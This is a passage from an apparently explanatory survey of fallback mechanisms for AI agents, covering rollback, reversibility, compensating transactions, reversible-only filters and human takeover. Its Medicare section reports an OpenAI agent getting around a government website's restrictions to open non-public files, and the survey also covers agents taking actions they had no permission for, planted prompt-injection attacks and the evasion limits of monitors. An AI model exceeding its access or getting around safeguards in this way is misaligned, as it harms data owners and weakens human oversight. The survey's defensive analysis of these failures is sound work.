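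Keeping the log outside the agent is sound, but Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested the defence. They acknowledge that the second model may misjudge calls or that an attacker may deceive it. Ordinary business could also cause errors. If the shop owes Bob $500 on each of two invoices, the second payment looks much like a repeat of the first, so the program may report the second invoice as paid without sending the money.

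For a known kind of payment, a simpler remedy is to have ordinary code, rather than the model, derive the reference from the invoice number. Every attempt to pay that invoice then carries the same reference, so the bank recognises the repeat. Wu and colleagues recommend guarantees of this type, along with transactions and lasting records of outside effects, but they also note that some of the many services agents use may not support such coordination. If a service only provides a way to look up past requests, the restored agent should check them before acting.

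### Going back without forgetting why

An agent that returns to an earlier point with no memory of its failure may fail the same way again, even if it changed nothing outside the system. Yu and colleagues designed a method that restores the environment and the conversation but keeps a summary of the failed attempt.

The method saves a checkpoint before every action. A reviewer, which is another call to the same model, examines the attempt every four to eight steps, or sooner if the agent asks for a rollback. If the reviewer decides that the attempt has stopped making progress, the model identifies the steps that probably caused the failure. Among them, it chooses the latest checkpoint that avoids the obstacle, to keep as much good work as possible. Before restoring that checkpoint, the model records what it has learned about the environment, what the attempt achieved and why it failed. It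 states these as history, because a door the agent opened in the abandoned attempt is closed again after the restore.

Yu and colleagues measured the effects of going back and remembering separately on 271 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Model | No recovery | Lessons only | Rollback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
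| Qwen3-14B | 31.4 | 34.0 | 35.4 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9 | 70.5 | 69.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 79.7 |

The combination did clearly better than either part for the two stronger models, but rollback alone produced most of the gain for the weakest. Averaged over the three sets of tasks, the full method beat the best of the five main alternatives by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model.

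Rollback can also hurt performance when the agent uses it badly. With DeepSeek-V3, an earlier method, GA-Rollback, completed 48% of tasks on average, against 63% for the same model with no recovery. On ScienceWorld, GA-Rollback went back about three times per task, while Yu and colleagues' method did so less than once. The benefit seems to depend on choosing when to go back and how far, and their method uses about ten extra model calls per task to make these decisions.

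### How far the tests resemble real work

These results are good evidence that an agent can often still finish a task after a rollback, provided the environment is rolled back too. In ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the software can reset the simulation and replay the actions up to the chosen checkpoint. This works because nobody else acts in the simulation and repeating the early actions does no harm. In a live shop, replaying the first four steps of the migration would email every customer again.

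The third set of tasks, GAIA, is closer to office work. Its questions require searching the web, running code and handling files. The software restored the agent's files along with its conversation and deleted any files the abandoned attempt had created. The new method scored 1 to 4 percentage points higher on GAIA than no recovery did. For every model, this gain was smaller than on either simulation. Yu and colleagues attribute the strongest model's smaller gain partly to a limit of 24 steps per task, which left little room for a second attempt. They also state that their method cannot retract an email or undo other irreversible acts.

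The experiments measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether restoring an earlier version prevented harm to people. In a simulation, those two goals hardly conflict. Some real work is similar. A coding agent that edits a private copy of a program can go back any number of times until it publishes the change. The migration agent can go back only until step 3, when customers' orders begin to depend on its work.

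## What makes an action reversible

The migration agent redirects new orders with one tool call, and another call can send new orders back to the old database, but it doesn't move the orders that arrived in between. An undo command can work as documented and still leave some of an action's effects in place. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on everything it changed and on who has relied on the change since.

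### The agent's state and the state of the world

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study agents whose users change their instructions halfway through a task. They divide the situation at time t into the epistemic state Eₜ, which is the agent's context and the information it has gathered, and the world state Wₜ, which is what the agent has changed outside itself. A program can always restore an earlier Eₜ by cutting off the end of the conversation, but how much of Wₜ can be restored depends on the actions that produced it. Cutting the conversation may also delete the only record of why the agent sent an email, and Ding and colleagues point out that outside commitments need to stay traceable to the internal records that authorised them.

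Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on W. The effect of carrying out action a is written exec(a), and ∘ joins two effects, with the right-hand one happening first.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | W does not change | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Some action a⁻¹ restores W exactly: exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) = identity | Creating a file, then deleting it |
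| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a later action leaves W acceptable | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

The name of the first class, "idempotent", is misleading. Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to $12 meets that definition even though it can change the price. Zhai and colleagues need the stronger condition that the action changes nothing.

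A new instruction may conflict with something the agent has already done. If that action was reversible, the agent only has to perform its inverse. If it was compensable, some loss is unavoidable, and if it was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instruction. Once the agent has acted, a better model cannot make the action easier to undo, but different tools can, such as a booking service that allows free cancellation.

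Zhai and colleagues also tested a rule for handling changed instructions. The agent goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, and undoes or compensates everything from there on. They ran it with the model DeepSeek-V3 on event planning, travel booking and report publishing, 144 times for each method. The rule discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over. A separate instance of the same model scored the two methods' results similarly, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of five. An agent that knew the final instructions from the start scored 3.79, so compensating gave worse results than avoiding the mistake. The gap may be wider in real use, because the tools were simulated and the actions affected no real people.

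### Three conditions for exact restoration

An exact inverse is harder to find than the table suggests. Suppose the agent sets the price of a lamp to $12. The shop's price list now looks the same whether the old price was $10 or $11, so no command that uses only the current list can restore the old price in both cases. Setting a flag, one of Zhai and colleagues' examples of a reversible action, has the same problem, because unsetting the flag restores the original state only if it was unset before.

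Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists.
2. The agent already has permission to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Saving the lamp's old price meets the first condition. An agent fails the second if it may remove a colleague's access to the accounts but may not grant it, even though the log shows exactly what access the colleague had. The third condition fails once a customer sees the lamp at the wrong price. If W contains only the shop's records, the price change is reversible under Zhai and colleagues' definition but not under Waghmare and Sufi's, which suits agents in business better because a customer who ordered at $12 expects to pay $12.

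Waghmare and Sufi call an action compensable if a known further step leads to a state that the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) accepts. The step must take a limited amount of effort that the principal can know in advance. They add a class that Zhai and colleagues lack, "hard to recover", for cases where recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. The colleague's lost access belongs there. But the principal's acceptance is a poor test when someone else bears the remaining harm. A customer who has driven to a closed store because of a false notice may not think a correction makes up for it, even if the shop does.

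### Reversible is not the same as recoverable

An irreversible action can leave the world in a safe state. Once every order is in the new database, step 5 of the migration permanently deletes the old database and the backup. No orders are lost, and the shop can keep running even if the agent halts immediately afterwards.

A reversible action can also do harm before anyone undoes it. Suppose an agent working for an online shop turns off the night-time alerts to engineers so that its upgrade doesn't wake them. It has a record of the old setting and permission to restore it, and no outsider sees the change. If the website fails at 2 a.m., no engineer is alerted, and the shop takes no orders until morning. The agent can then restore the setting exactly, but the shop has still lost the night's sales.

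A test of reversibility compares the state before the action with the state after the undo, but Simplex requires the system to stay out of the failure set at every moment in between. If an action takes the system from s to s′ and the undo returns it to s, the system has still passed through s′, which may be in the failure set. An undo can therefore serve as a fallback only if it takes effect before the harm occurs.

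### Sagas and compensating transactions

Database researchers faced a related problem in the 1980s. A transaction groups several changes so that the database makes either all of them or none. While a long transaction runs, it holds on to parts of the database and delays shorter ones. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed writing a long transaction as a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, with other work allowed in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

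Let T₁, T₂, … be the transactions, and let Cᵢ compensate Tᵢ. If T₄ fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁, in that order. For example, a shop might reserve two mugs for a customer, charge the customer's card and book a courier. If no courier is available, the system refunds the charge and then releases the mugs. This does not restore the original state. Another customer may have seen "sold out" in the meantime and bought a mug elsewhere.

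Compensation can still be better than restoring a saved state. Suppose the shop has ten mugs, the saga reserves two, and another customer then buys three, which leaves five. If the system restores the saved figure, the website offers ten mugs when the warehouse holds seven. If it adds two to the current figure, it gets the correct number, seven. More generally, the agent's action a followed by somebody else's action b turns the state s into b(a(s)). Restoring the saved copy gives s, but the right result is usually b(s), the state that would exist if only the other person had acted. Compensation reaches b(s) here because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order.

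*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to groups of language-model agents. The system pairs each operation with a compensating one and records the operation's inputs, its results and the model's reasoning. It also keeps a graph of the dependencies between operations. For example, a hotel booking may make sense only with a particular flight. If the flight booking fails, the system uses the graph to find the bookings that depended on it and runs their compensations in reverse order. Separate agents with narrower contexts validate the results at critical points, because Chang and Geng do not trust a model to check its own work.

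According to Chang and Geng, a failed workflow ends in a "coherently compensated return to the original state". This overstates what compensation can do, because a hotel, for example, may keep the deposit or refuse to cancel. It also matters who writes the compensating operations. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that looks for a way to undo an action before allowing it, reports that SagaLLM's recovery relies on logic generated by a language model. In Simplex terms, the fallback is then as unverified as the agent it replaces.

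### Messages that have left the system

Engineers who restart crashed programs from checkpoints also face effects they cannot undo. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002), in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, explain that if a program rolls back to before it sent a message, the receiving program must roll back to before it received that message. Otherwise the receiver holds a message that the sender has no record of sending. One rollback can force another, and in the worst case every program goes back to its start.

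Rollback works only while every receiver can also return to an earlier state. As Elnozahy and colleagues note, a printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot retrieve money it has paid out. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state from which it sent that output, whatever fails later. They call this the output commit problem. A system can solve it by holding the output until it has saved enough information to reconstruct that state.

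Saving an agent's state before it sends a message protects against a crash after a correct message. If the message was wrong, recovery only restores the state in which the agent decided to send it. For agents, the delay before sending is more useful as time to check the message, because a mistake corrected before then has no consequences.

Deleting a message after it has been sent may achieve little. Suppose an agent posts a customer's home address in a public forum and deletes it a minute later. The forum returns to its earlier state, but anyone who read the post still knows the address. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

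Waghmare and Sufi treat incidental notifications differently. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar program emails the participants, the action's reversibility class depends only on whether the agent can restore the calendar entry. This rule is harder to defend, because a participant may cancel a train ticket before the agent moves the meeting back. They acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

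### Undoing an action after others have worked

Waghmare and Sufi ran experiments on undoing an agent's action after somebody else has worked on the same material. In the first, the agent edited a text file and another writer sometimes changed it afterwards. They compared restoring a saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and merging with the saved copy to remove the agent's change from the current version.

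| Later edit by someone else | Write back the saved copy | Write it back only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

The outcomes were the same for all four versions of the file. In the second row, the merge reaches b(s). In the third, no program can work out b(s), because nobody knows what the colleague would have written on that line if the agent had not changed it. Leaving the file for a person to sort out is then the better choice, though it does not complete the recovery.

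They then tested tools for Git, which records successive versions of a project, and SQLite, a small database program. There were six tools and 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts. The ordinary undo usually worked when nobody else had intervened, but several cases went wrong:

- **Saving a version in Git.** The undo steps back by one version. After a colleague had saved another version, it removed the colleague's version from the project's history and kept the agent's. The colleague's file did remain on disk.
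- **Completing a merge in Git.** The undo restored the files but lost the record that two lines of work were being combined.
- **Creating a table in SQLite.** The undo deletes the table. If a colleague had added a row to it, the row disappeared too.
- **Changing a row in SQLite.** The database made the change permanent before the tool returned, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel.

A saved copy of the old value made the changed row recoverable. Waghmare and Sufi wrote the old value back only if the row still held what the agent had put there. This restored the row when a colleague had changed a different one, and it left the colleague's value alone when the agent and the colleague had changed the same row.

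The deleted table is the most instructive case because the database afterwards matched its original state exactly, even though the colleague's row was lost. A test that only compares the final state with the original would have counted this as a perfect recovery. Waghmare and Sufi recommend also checking that legitimate later work has survived.

The scenarios were chosen to test particular claims about undoing, so the results don't show how often such losses occur in practice. The other writer also finished before the undo began in every case, so the tests don't cover the harder case of two people changing the same thing at once. But one failure is enough to disprove a claim that a command always undoes an action.

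Even closing a browser tab is not always reversible. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a formatted editor did not come back in any of them. The browsers' settings also differed, so the browser may not explain the difference. An agent's designer would have to test the set-up rather than rely on the name of the command.

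### Reversible steps that cannot be reversed together

Suppose a shop keeps two copies of its customer list. An agent can delete either copy and restore it from the other, so each deletion is reversible while the other copy exists. Once the agent has deleted both, it cannot recover the list.

When an agent has two copies of a file, it can undo the deletion of either one only while the other exists, so deleting one makes deleting the other irreversible. If every action had an inverse that worked in every state, the agent could undo any sequence by applying the inverses in reverse order, since a⁻¹ ∘ b⁻¹ ∘ b ∘ a = identity. Labeling a tool reversible or irreversible in advance is therefore not enough, because the same call can be reversible in one state and irreversible in the next.

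Kang and colleagues score a sequence of actions by its least reversible step, on a scale from 0 to 1. If deleting either of two copies scores 0.9, deleting both also scores 0.9, although it should score 0 because no copy would remain. Their system can check a condition such as "another copy exists" against the current records if a person has written that condition down. However, it does not fully simulate the state that each step would leave, so it could approve both deletions if the agent proposed them together. Kang and colleagues call the undo sequence it finds a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed.

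Two steps can also disclose information when neither would do so alone. Reading a customer's phone number changes nothing, but if the agent then includes the number in a request for a web page, whoever runs the website has it. The software that Waghmare and Sufi built to classify tool calls can therefore track earlier events in a session. Once the agent has read data, the software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list.

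### The Medicare files

An agent can disclose information just by reading it, because the company that runs the agent may be an outsider. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* recounts that the agent got around the site's restrictions and opened non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

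The agent also created a small test file on the site, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The site's operator can delete the test file, but nobody can undo the reading. OpenAI can delete any copies it holds, which is a form of compensation, but the Australian government would have to rely on the company's word that none remain.

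Zhai and colleagues' definitions put reading a file in the class of actions that never need undoing, and Waghmare and Sufi also normally rate a read as having no effect. That is reasonable when the agent has a right to the data. When it does not, reading leaves the files unchanged, but their owner loses control over who knows the contents.

The delay made matters worse. Information Age dates the access to 19 June, Australian time, and reports that OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, 54 days later. On 10 September, 83 days after the access, the company notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, by emailing a public mailbox. The government's own systems had detected nothing.

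If one of the files had contained a password, an agency that learned of the access in June could have changed it before anyone used it. In September, it would have to change the password and also find out whether anyone had used it, and the logs needed for that might no longer exist. Compensation often has a deadline too. If a supplier accepts cancellations for 30 days, a company that takes 54 days to notice an agent's mistaken order has to pay for it.

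## Restricting the agent to reversible actions

A halt stops an agent's useful work along with the harmful part. A milder fallback would keep the agent running after an alarm, but only let it read, write drafts, run simulations and make changes that somebody can still undo. A filter between the agent and its tools would refuse every other call. The agent would still be unverified, so to follow the Simplex approach, engineers would have to verify the filter and whatever performs the undo.

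### A mode for use after an alarm

Suppose an alarm goes off just after the migration agent has redirected new orders and left twelve stranded in the old database. If the agent halts, those twelve orders stay there and fail on the third day. Restoring the backup erases them. In reversible-only mode, the agent could compare the two databases, find the twelve orders and copy them into a holding table that the staff do not see yet and that a script can delete. Somebody still has to release the orders to the staff, but that is a small step, and they have almost three days to take it.

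The mode works only if the alarm comes early enough. If it comes after step 5, the agent has already deleted the old database. And the filter holds back only new calls, so a deletion the agent scheduled before the alarm still runs.

A company could instead apply the restriction all the time. The restriction would then not depend on an alarm, but it would limit the agent on every task, including the many in which nothing is wrong. If the restriction begins only after an alarm, the agent works normally until then, and a false alarm does less damage than it would with a halt because the agent keeps working. Under the limit that Wan and colleagues proved for monitors, when δ = 0.9, a monitor that misses 1% of unsafe actions must raise a false alarm on at least 9% of safe ones. A company might tolerate a temporary restriction that often, but probably not a halt.

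Most published mechanisms restrict the agent all the time. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard comes closest to an alarm mode, because it tightens its rules once the agent has read data. However, reading data is an ordinary event, not a sign of trouble.

### Learning where there is no way back

The idea is older than language-model agents. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A robot that knocks its work off the table during training can't continue until a person puts it back. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number of these manual resets by training two policies, or rules for choosing an action in each state. The forward policy learned the task, while the reset policy learned to return to the starting state.

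Training the reset policy also produces a value estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, Q(s, a) is the estimated probability that the reset policy can still reset successfully after action a. The software executes the forward policy's action only if Q(s, a) is above a threshold. Otherwise the reset policy takes over.

This is the Simplex test with a learned estimate in place of a verified region. The estimate may be wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained several. Under their most cautious rule, the reset policy takes over if any estimate falls below the threshold. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps the agent needed to solve the task. When a simulated robot learned to push a puck, the method needed half as many manual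 resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward, although it learned somewhat more slowly.

The method assumes that the agent can finish the task in a state from which it can return. One of the grid worlds had two equally good goals, only one of which allowed a return, and the reset policy kept the agent away from the other. If the irreversible goal had been the only one, the same rule would have blocked the task. It would also block the database migration, because the last step deletes the old database and the backup.

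Krakovna and colleagues developed a different approach, relative reachability. As Waghmare and Sufi summarise it, this approach penalises the agent for disrupting the states it can still reach. The agent will still close those states off if it gains more by doing so than it loses to the penalty.

Kang and colleagues describe two later methods, both from 2021, that learn other signals. One estimates which of two states tends to come first. An intact vase always comes before a broken one, which suggests that breaking a vase is irreversible. The other learns a measure of risk and uses it to identify zones where recovery is needed.

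Learning of this kind requires failures. A simulated robot can fall off a cliff thousands of times, but no shop would let an agent lose customers' orders to find out which calls it can't undo. Designers of filters for language-model agents have mostly written the rules by hand instead.

### Labelling tools in advance

The simplest filter looks up a label for each tool. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for programs to offer tools to agents. A reversible-only mode could use their labels as follows.

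| Class | Tools | In reversible-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | Allow |
| Restorable | 31 | Allow |
| Compensable | 18 | Allow within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | 39 | Refuse |
| Irreversible | 115 | Refuse |

The mode would allow about two thirds of the tools without conditions, but nearly all of these change nothing. Of the 203 tools that have an effect, only 31 are restorable, and 115 are in the least reversible class.

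Even the figure of 31 may be too high. The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi, who also built the classifier, wrote with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed a sample that included all 31 tools labelled restorable, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 of the 148 tools he rated. He rated 67 as less reversible than the draft labels did and six as more reversible, and he classed only two as restorable. The ratings differed partly because of different assumptions about whether an outsider would see the change.

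Relying on the labels supplied with tools to identify reversible actions is unsafe. The registry classifies ten tools as irreversible even though their own labels mark them as read-only. Under the protocol, such labels are untrusted unless they come from a trusted source.

Waghmare and Sufi then applied the session guard to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two sets of benchmark tasks. In 949 of the runs, the data contained a planted malicious instruction. The attack reached its goal in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29. The session guard would have held all 29 actions for approval, while a rule that holds every write and lets every read through would have held 18.

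The other 11 cases all depend on the modelling choice to treat fetching a web page as a possible leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted it as an ordinary read, the guard also held only 18. Nobody reran the agents with the guard in place, so the result doesn't show what an agent would do after a refusal.

The guard did not reduce the number of approval requests. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for the read/write rule, or about 1.6 per run for each.

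### Finding the way back, or creating it

POLAR, the system of Kang and colleagues, searches for a way to undo each individual tool call instead of giving each tool a fixed label. It uses handwritten rules that specify, for each tool, which other tool reverses its effect, under what conditions and with what loss. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no sequence of undo steps or if the sequence scores below 0.80.

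Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six fairly small models and 150 runs for each combination of model and setting. The average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The gains were largest for weaker models on the airline tasks, where Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.29 to 0.47. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, did worse in all three settings. In retail, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The calls POLAR refused most often in that setting were returns and exchanges, which customers may have been entitled to request.

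It is also doubtful that the search for undo steps produced the gains. Kang and colleagues tested one small model on the airline tasks with a version of the filter that had no usable undo rules and so refused nearly every change. This version raised the reward by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes may do better simply by making fewer changes. Kang and colleagues also point out that the reward does not directly measure how much harm the filter prevented.

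A system can also make actions reversible by saving the state they would change. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) proposes doing this before every destructive action, in a process separate from the agent. Fokou treats that process as trusted but assumes that an attacker may control the agent. The separation is sound, because an agent that could alter the saved copies could prevent recovery. Fokou's main result is that the system blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks with no false positives, which measures how well it refuses calls but not how well it restores what a bad call has changed.

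Rollback of any kind is rare in this literature. Ding and colleagues call it "the rarest capability" in their survey of agents that keep lasting state, though they don't claim the survey is exhaustive.

### Undo as part of the repair

STRATUS, a group of language-model agents that repair faults in cloud services, is the most developed example of working under this restriction. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measure how bad a state s is by its severity,

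μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a total outage has infinite severity. Each attempt at a repair has four steps:

1. The system records the current state.
2. An agent runs up to 20 commands, and the system adds the earlier state of each object they change to a stack.
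3. The system measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If it is higher, the system works back through the stack, most recent change first, and restores each object.

In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent installs a faulty software version. The severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the system undoes the attempt and the severity returns to 15.

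STRATUS rejects commands that it cannot undo or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, when an agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to backup storage instead. Engineers could verify the undo procedure, unlike compensating actions written by a language model, because no model decides how to carry it out.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its starting level between attempts. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. They concede that exact undo is hard when an application keeps its own state or interacts with outside systems.

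The proof does not cover states during an attempt. Chen and colleagues call these states hidden because the other agents do not see them, but customers do. In another illustration, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, which counts as a success. If the shop can't take orders when severity is above 20, the system enters the failure set during the upgrade, which Simplex would not permit. The severity measure μ can also miss harm entirely. For example, it stays the same if an agent deletes customer records without triggering an alert.

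The evaluation used two collections of simulated cloud failures. With GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed nine of 13 problems in AIOpsLab (69%), while the best of the other agents using the same model fixed 46%. In ITBench, it fixed 50% of 18 problems, compared with 9% for the benchmark's own agent. However, STRATUS solved eight ITBench problems by restarting components, which worked because the simulated faults disappeared after a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix real faults.

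With only one attempt per problem, STRATUS fixed two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems. When it could retry but had to continue from the state its last attempt had left, it fixed three. With both undo and retry, it fixed nine. The sample is small, but the large difference suggests that undo can help an agent finish a task as well as limit the damage. With undo and retry, STRATUS took about 14 minutes per problem, compared with one minute for a single attempt.

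In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on STRATUS, retested it with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 90 harder problems. For comparison, they ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same model. The figures are percentages of failures fixed.

| | No unrelated disturbances | Unrelated disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| Claude Code | 75.6 | 76.3 |

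The disturbances were brief problems, unrelated to the fault, that went away without a repair. They made all the agents worse at diagnosis, but only STRATUS lost much of its ability to fix failures. This may be because a passing alert raises the severity just as STRATUS measures it, causing the system to undo a good repair, though Clark and colleagues did not test this. Real services have such disturbances all the time, so a rule for when to undo needs a measure that can distinguish them from the effects of the agent's own actions.

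### How much work remains

An agent in reversible-only mode can do a large part of a repair. In tests by Clark and colleagues, 60% to 72% of tool calls only read the system's state, and agents made about 19 to 28 of these read-only calls before their first change. The restricted agent could therefore complete the diagnosis. It could often try a repair too. Cloud platforms such as Kubernetes keep a record of what should be running and adjust the system to match it, so restoring the old record reverses many changes.

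In customer service, an agent restricted to reversible actions can do much less. Waghmare and Sufi's replay included 770 successful runs without an attack. In only 119 of these, about 15%, the session guard would have held none of the agent's calls for approval. The read/write rule gives 118, so knowing which writes were reversible made almost no difference. Saving a copy before changing private files added one more run. Most of these tasks probably require changing somebody's booking, order or account, and such changes can seldom be reversed.

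The 15% is a rough guide, because the agents in the replay were not trying to avoid irreversible calls. An agent that knew about the restriction could prepare the rest of its work as drafts. For the migration, it could make the backup, copy the records and write the email to customers. Drafting works less well when later steps depend on the result of an earlier one. An agent planning a trip can't choose a hotel until it knows which flight the airline has confirmed.

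### Harm before the undo

The mode's safety depends on how fast the undo is. Suppose the agent sets the wrong price for a lamp, a monitor notices after ten minutes, and the undo takes another two. If the shop sells two lamps an hour on average, at random times, the chance that a customer buys one at the wrong price in those 12 minutes is

1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33%.

The same change to a lamp that sells once a month would almost certainly be harmless, but a filter that checks only the type of call would treat both changes the same way.

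Reading can also do harm. The 11 attacks that only the session guard stopped show that a restricted agent must not have free access to the web, even to read. This rules out much of the research the agent could otherwise do.

Undoing actions also requires an accurate record of what has happened. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of tests for how agents recover from faults, gives an example in which a payment service charges a card but its reply is lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. An undo stack that lists only confirmed calls would omit the charge, so the system must check with the payment service, as a restored agent must.

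Undoing changes is even harder when more than one agent makes them. STRATUS avoids the problem by letting only one agent make changes at a time, but a company can't require that of its customers and staff. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records with its changes, so that a program can find and reverse only that task's changes. It treats rolling back a single agent's changes across files, databases and web services as unsolved.

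Finally, the filter has to enforce the restriction, because instructing the agent is not enough. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested current agents on 20 realistic repair tasks. The best result, by GPT-6 Astra, was 65%, and common failures included actions the agents had no permission to take.

### The last irreversible step

Many tasks end with an irreversible step, so an agent in reversible-only mode finishes with a list of pending steps that a person or another system must carry out. After the alarm in the migration, the list would include releasing the twelve orders, sending 5,000 emails and deleting the old database.

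Letting the agent resume irreversible actions once the alarm has cleared is reasonable only if somebody has found what caused the alarm. If the alarm stopped because the restricted agent could no longer do anything to trigger it, people can't infer how the agent will behave when the restriction ends. A program could release the pending steps after a fixed delay, as some email services do with outgoing messages. This gives people time to object, but if nobody reviews the steps, they go ahead as they would have without the restriction.

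For a familiar step, a verified script can check the conditions itself. For example, before the old database is deleted, the script could confirm that every order in it is also in the new one. It should read both databases directly rather than rely on the agent's report, since the agent is the untrusted component.

A person must therefore decide whether to approve unfamiliar steps. The restriction can make the decision easier, because one person can review the whole list at the end instead of answering a request every few minutes. But there is more to check at once, and the suspect agent has written all of it. A false statement in a drafted email or a hidden fault in a script is harmless until the person approves it, but after that the mistake is irreversible.

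Refusing to approve anything can also be unsafe. If nobody releases the holding table in time, the twelve orders fail on the third day, as they would have after a halt.

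## Handing the task to a human

Several of the fallbacks above depend on a person. Nowaczyk's supervisor halts the agent and alerts someone, Baheri and Wei treat halting as safe because a human takes control, and an agent in reversible-only mode leaves steps for somebody else to carry out. A person is an attractive fallback for open-ended work because people can deal with tasks that nobody foresaw. But the person is unverified, may be asleep or busy, and usually knows less about the task than the agent did.

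### Approving, answering, taking over and shutting down

A company that promises human oversight of its agents may mean any of four jobs.

| Job | Who acts afterwards | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Approving one action | The agent | Allowing the agent to delete the old database |
| Answering a question | The agent | Telling the agent whether to copy cancelled orders |
| Taking over the task | The person | Finding the twelve stranded orders and finishing the migration |
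| Supervising a shutdown | The person, until the shop can be left alone | Copying the twelve orders across and postponing the rest |

A human serves as a fallback when they take over from the agent or supervise its shutdown. A human who approves actions is part of the monitor, and one who answers questions informs an agent that stays in control. Brettin and colleagues quote a similar distinction for cars from SAE J3016. In remote assistance, a distant human advises a system that keeps driving, whereas in remote driving the human does some or all of the steering and braking.

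The robotaxi company Waymo relies on remote assistants who, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026), do not watch the vehicles continuously. They respond when a car's software requests information, and the software can reject their advice. This works when the software detects that it is uncertain. It would not have helped when Cruise's software misjudged where the pedestrian was, because nothing would have triggered a request. Similarly, the migration agent will not ask about the twelve stranded orders unless it has found them.

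### Conditions for a takeover

A person can safely take over a task if five conditions hold:

1. The world stays out of the failure set while the person is on the way.
2. Enough time then remains to work out what to do and do it.
3. The person understands what the agent has done and what is still in progress.
4. The person has the skill to do the work.
5. The person has the authority, which includes both the passwords and the right to make the decisions involved.

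Let H be the time for which the situation stays safe if nobody acts. If the person takes r to respond, u to understand the work and a to make the necessary correction, the first two conditions require

r + u + a ≤ H.

For the twelve stranded orders, H is 72 hours. If the alarm goes off at 6 p.m. on Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, r is 63 hours, which leaves nine hours for everything else. If Monday is a public holiday, r is 87 hours and the orders fail before anyone looks at them. The recoverable region of a human fallback therefore depends on the calendar as well as the state of the shop. A monitor that allowed step 3 on Tuesday morning might have to refuse it on Friday evening.

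Giving a human more time to take over does not make up for a lack of skill or authority. An engineer who cannot log in to the new database can only watch, and even an engineer with access may not be authorized to tell 5,000 customers that the shop's last email was wrong.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people tend to lack skill and understanding just when they need them. It mainly discusses process plants in which automatic controls handle normal operation and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers may automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but they still leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate".

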